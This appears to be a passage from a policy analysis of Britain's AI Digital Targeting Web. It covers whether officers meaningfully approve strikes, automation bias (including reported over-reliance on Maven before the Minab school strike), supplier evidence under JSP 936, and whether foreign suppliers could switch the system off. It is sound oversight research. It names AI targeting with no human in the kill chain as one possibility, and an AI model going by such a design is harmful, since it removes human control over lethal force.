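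Tollast and colleagues describe how full automation could work. A drone would investigate something a satellite had detected and instantly send the coordinates to an artillery unit, with "no human involvement in the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. They present this as a possibility the Web opens up, not as something British forces do. POST, which consulted the Ministry, describes the Web as decision support for human operators, and in its example of an attack on a British base, people order the strike.

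The slides are good evidence of what officials wanted companies to hear in March 2026. They give companies a reason to offer a faster design and little reason to offer one with a pause. But slides are not a contract, a rule of engagement or a record of how soldiers use a system, so they cannot prove that the Web attacks anything without human approval. Nor does the phrase "validate AI outputs" prove that somebody always checks. To find out, a reviewer would need the team's analysis of which functions it has given to software, the settings in the fielded version and the logs of actual decisions.

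The Ministry could resolve the contradiction in the new policy frameworks for "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI" that it promised in the Defence Investment Plan. Until those frameworks appear, JSP 936 binds the Web's teams, regardless of the principles officials present on slides.

### Why an officer may not refuse

Even if every strike needs an officer's approval, the officer may approve almost everything, partly for lack of time. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

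By some accounts that Tollast and colleagues cite, American forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, an average of one every 48 seconds. No single commander could have examined each strike at that rate. Individual decisions could still have taken longer than 48 seconds, because many teams worked at once and the campaign drew on decades of data.

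The time available for each decision depends largely on how many people the organisation employs to check targets. Checking 3,000 targets a day for ten minutes each takes 500 hours, which requires 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. Seven officers could spend only about a minute on each target. Tollast and colleagues note that digital targeting systems reduce the number of staff needed. A ministry that cuts staff by the full amount is in effect choosing the one-minute check, even if its policy still calls for careful review.

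Reliable software creates a different problem. Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects as tanks and is wrong about ten. An attentive officer doubts eight of the ten mistakes, but also 5 per cent of the 990 real tanks, or roughly 50. Her doubts are therefore justified in only eight cases out of 58, or about one in seven. Each time she refuses to attack a real tank, it may escape and her colleagues may complain. She could easily learn to ignore her doubts, although acting on them would have prevented eight of the ten wrongful attacks.

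Some evidence of over-reliance on AI comes from the Iran war. American strikes on a school in Minab reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said some personnel at Central Command, which carried out the attack, "relied too much" on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Maven is a targeting platform from the American company Palantir. The officials' account supports a general worry about how staff used the software, but it does not establish that the software chose the school. Tollast and colleagues note that human error has been blamed. That is compatible with over-reliance, because accepting a bad recommendation without checking it is a human error.

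After the strike, according to the same account, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This could help, especially with outdated information about a building's use, but it could also make a hurried officer more willing to approve any target the software hasn't flagged.

The surrounding culture can also make it harder for an operator to refuse a target. A number of practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that they doubted the need for such strict legal and ethical safeguards, often because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them. If her commander shares that view and has a goal of "XX targets in XX time", each refusal counts against her unit. A formal right to refuse is much less useful to her if her performance is measured by the number of targets she approves.

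A team can test whether the officers' right to reject targets works by adding known mistakes to an exercise run at the pace expected in war and counting how many they catch. If officers catch nine out of ten with five minutes for each target but only two out of ten with 30 seconds, the team has learned how fast the Web can run before approval stops being a safeguard.

### What suppliers have to show

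Companies are writing much of the software between the sensor and the officer. Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* reports that the Ministry's tender for Asgard focused on the "Decide" part of targeting. Computer Weekly lists Oracle, BT, Faculty AI, Plextek and Deloitte among the suppliers, and quotes the Ministry as calling the arrangement "the primary delivery route for Asgard".

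JSP 936 covers suppliers' evidence in paragraphs 198 to 202. The directive requires the Ministry to have the same confidence in a supplier's software as in its own, so a sales demonstration with ten clear photographs of tanks would not be enough for labelling software. The team would need to know how the software performs on excavators, in snow and on damaged vehicles, and whether it shares training data with another supplier's product. It is difficult for any one company to answer that last question because its competitors may keep their data secret, and only the Ministry is in a position to ask all the suppliers.

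The evidence should also cover whether the Web can be stopped. A supplier can show that its own program shuts down in two seconds, but not that the 12 units with copies of the excavator's label will delete them. Deletion depends on the whole network, so the Ministry or a company responsible for joining the parts together has to test it. If 26 contracts each require a working off switch but none requires a test across all the products, every supplier could fulfil its contract and the Web could still fail to stop.

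Paragraphs 111 to 113 set separate rules for foreign AI, including a check by the RAISO against the 2022 policy. An ally may refuse to reveal how a classified model works, in which case the RAISO could ask for test results, run British trials or limit how British forces use the model. If none of these satisfies the RAISO, the rule gives grounds to refuse the model. The RAISO checks whether the AI is acceptable under British policy, and AI can meet that standard even if its owner can still withdraw it.

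### Could a foreign government or company switch it off?

That possibility is behind the "kill switch" worries that Cole and Wilkinson reported in Westminster. POST also notes that dependence on international technology companies can undermine national autonomy and create a security risk.

A supplier could disrupt British weapons without a secret command to disable them instantly. It could suspend an account, let a licence expire, stop hosting the software or withhold updates. Its government could order it to do any of these. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and Ukrainian users also lost access to satellite images they had been receiving through an American government programme.

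How quickly the loss of a service would affect Britain depends partly on where the software runs. Labelling software on a company's own servers could stop within seconds. A copy on a British computer might keep working for months without updates, though it would gradually get worse at recognising new or repainted enemy vehicles.

The Ministry wants to avoid such dependence. The Defence Investment Plan describes a "UK sovereign Digital Targeting Web", and the Challenge Book lists "Must maintain Sovereign control" among the conditions for upgrades, without defining the phrase. The Challenge Book is more specific about "semantic sovereignty", under which Britain keeps control of the categories that organise its data, such as what counts as a tank. This would make it easier to replace one company's software with another's, but it would not keep the first company's software running until the replacement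 was ready.

Paragraph 204 of JSP 936 concerns the Ministry's freedom to maintain and operate its AI. In practice, that freedom would depend on having the legal right to keep using a particular version, a copy on computers that Britain controls, and people who can repair it. During a war, a contract that provides the legal right would be of little help without those people.

The freedom to keep a system running is separate from the power to stop it, and the Ministry could have either without the other:

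| | The Ministry can keep it running alone | It needs the supplier to keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| **The Ministry can stop it** | Labelling software on British servers, with British technicians | A rented service that British staff can disconnect |
| **The Ministry cannot reliably stop it** | Copies on 200 vehicles that are often out of contact | A service built into other products, which only the supplier can separate |

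Making the system easy for the Ministry to stop can conflict with preventing others from stopping it. Copying the labelling software onto every vehicle protects Britain if a supplier changes its mind, but if the software has a fault, technicians must find and disable 200 copies. A single copy on a central server is easy to stop, both for the Ministry and for anyone else who controls the server. A copy that expires unless headquarters renews it each day will eventually stop by itself after a recall, but it will also stop if an enemy jams headquarters for long enough. If the supplier issues the renewals, it can stop the software by withholding them, which is the kind of kill switch that worries Westminster.

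A supplier's ability to intervene is sometimes useful. The company may be the first to learn, from another customer's complaint, that a new version mistakes excavators for tanks. The Ministry would want to hear about it at once and might want the company to withdraw that version from every headquarters, but not without warning while British troops were using the Web to find enemy artillery. A contract could require the supplier to report dangerous faults immediately and leave the decision to disconnect with a British officer.

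That officer will find the decision easier if her staff can work without the software. RUSI's November paper recommends testing the Web's integration at realistic scale. On one day of those exercises, the organisers could disconnect the labelling software without notice, telling half the units that it has a fault and the other half that the supplier has withdrawn it. They could then count how many old labels are still in use by evening.
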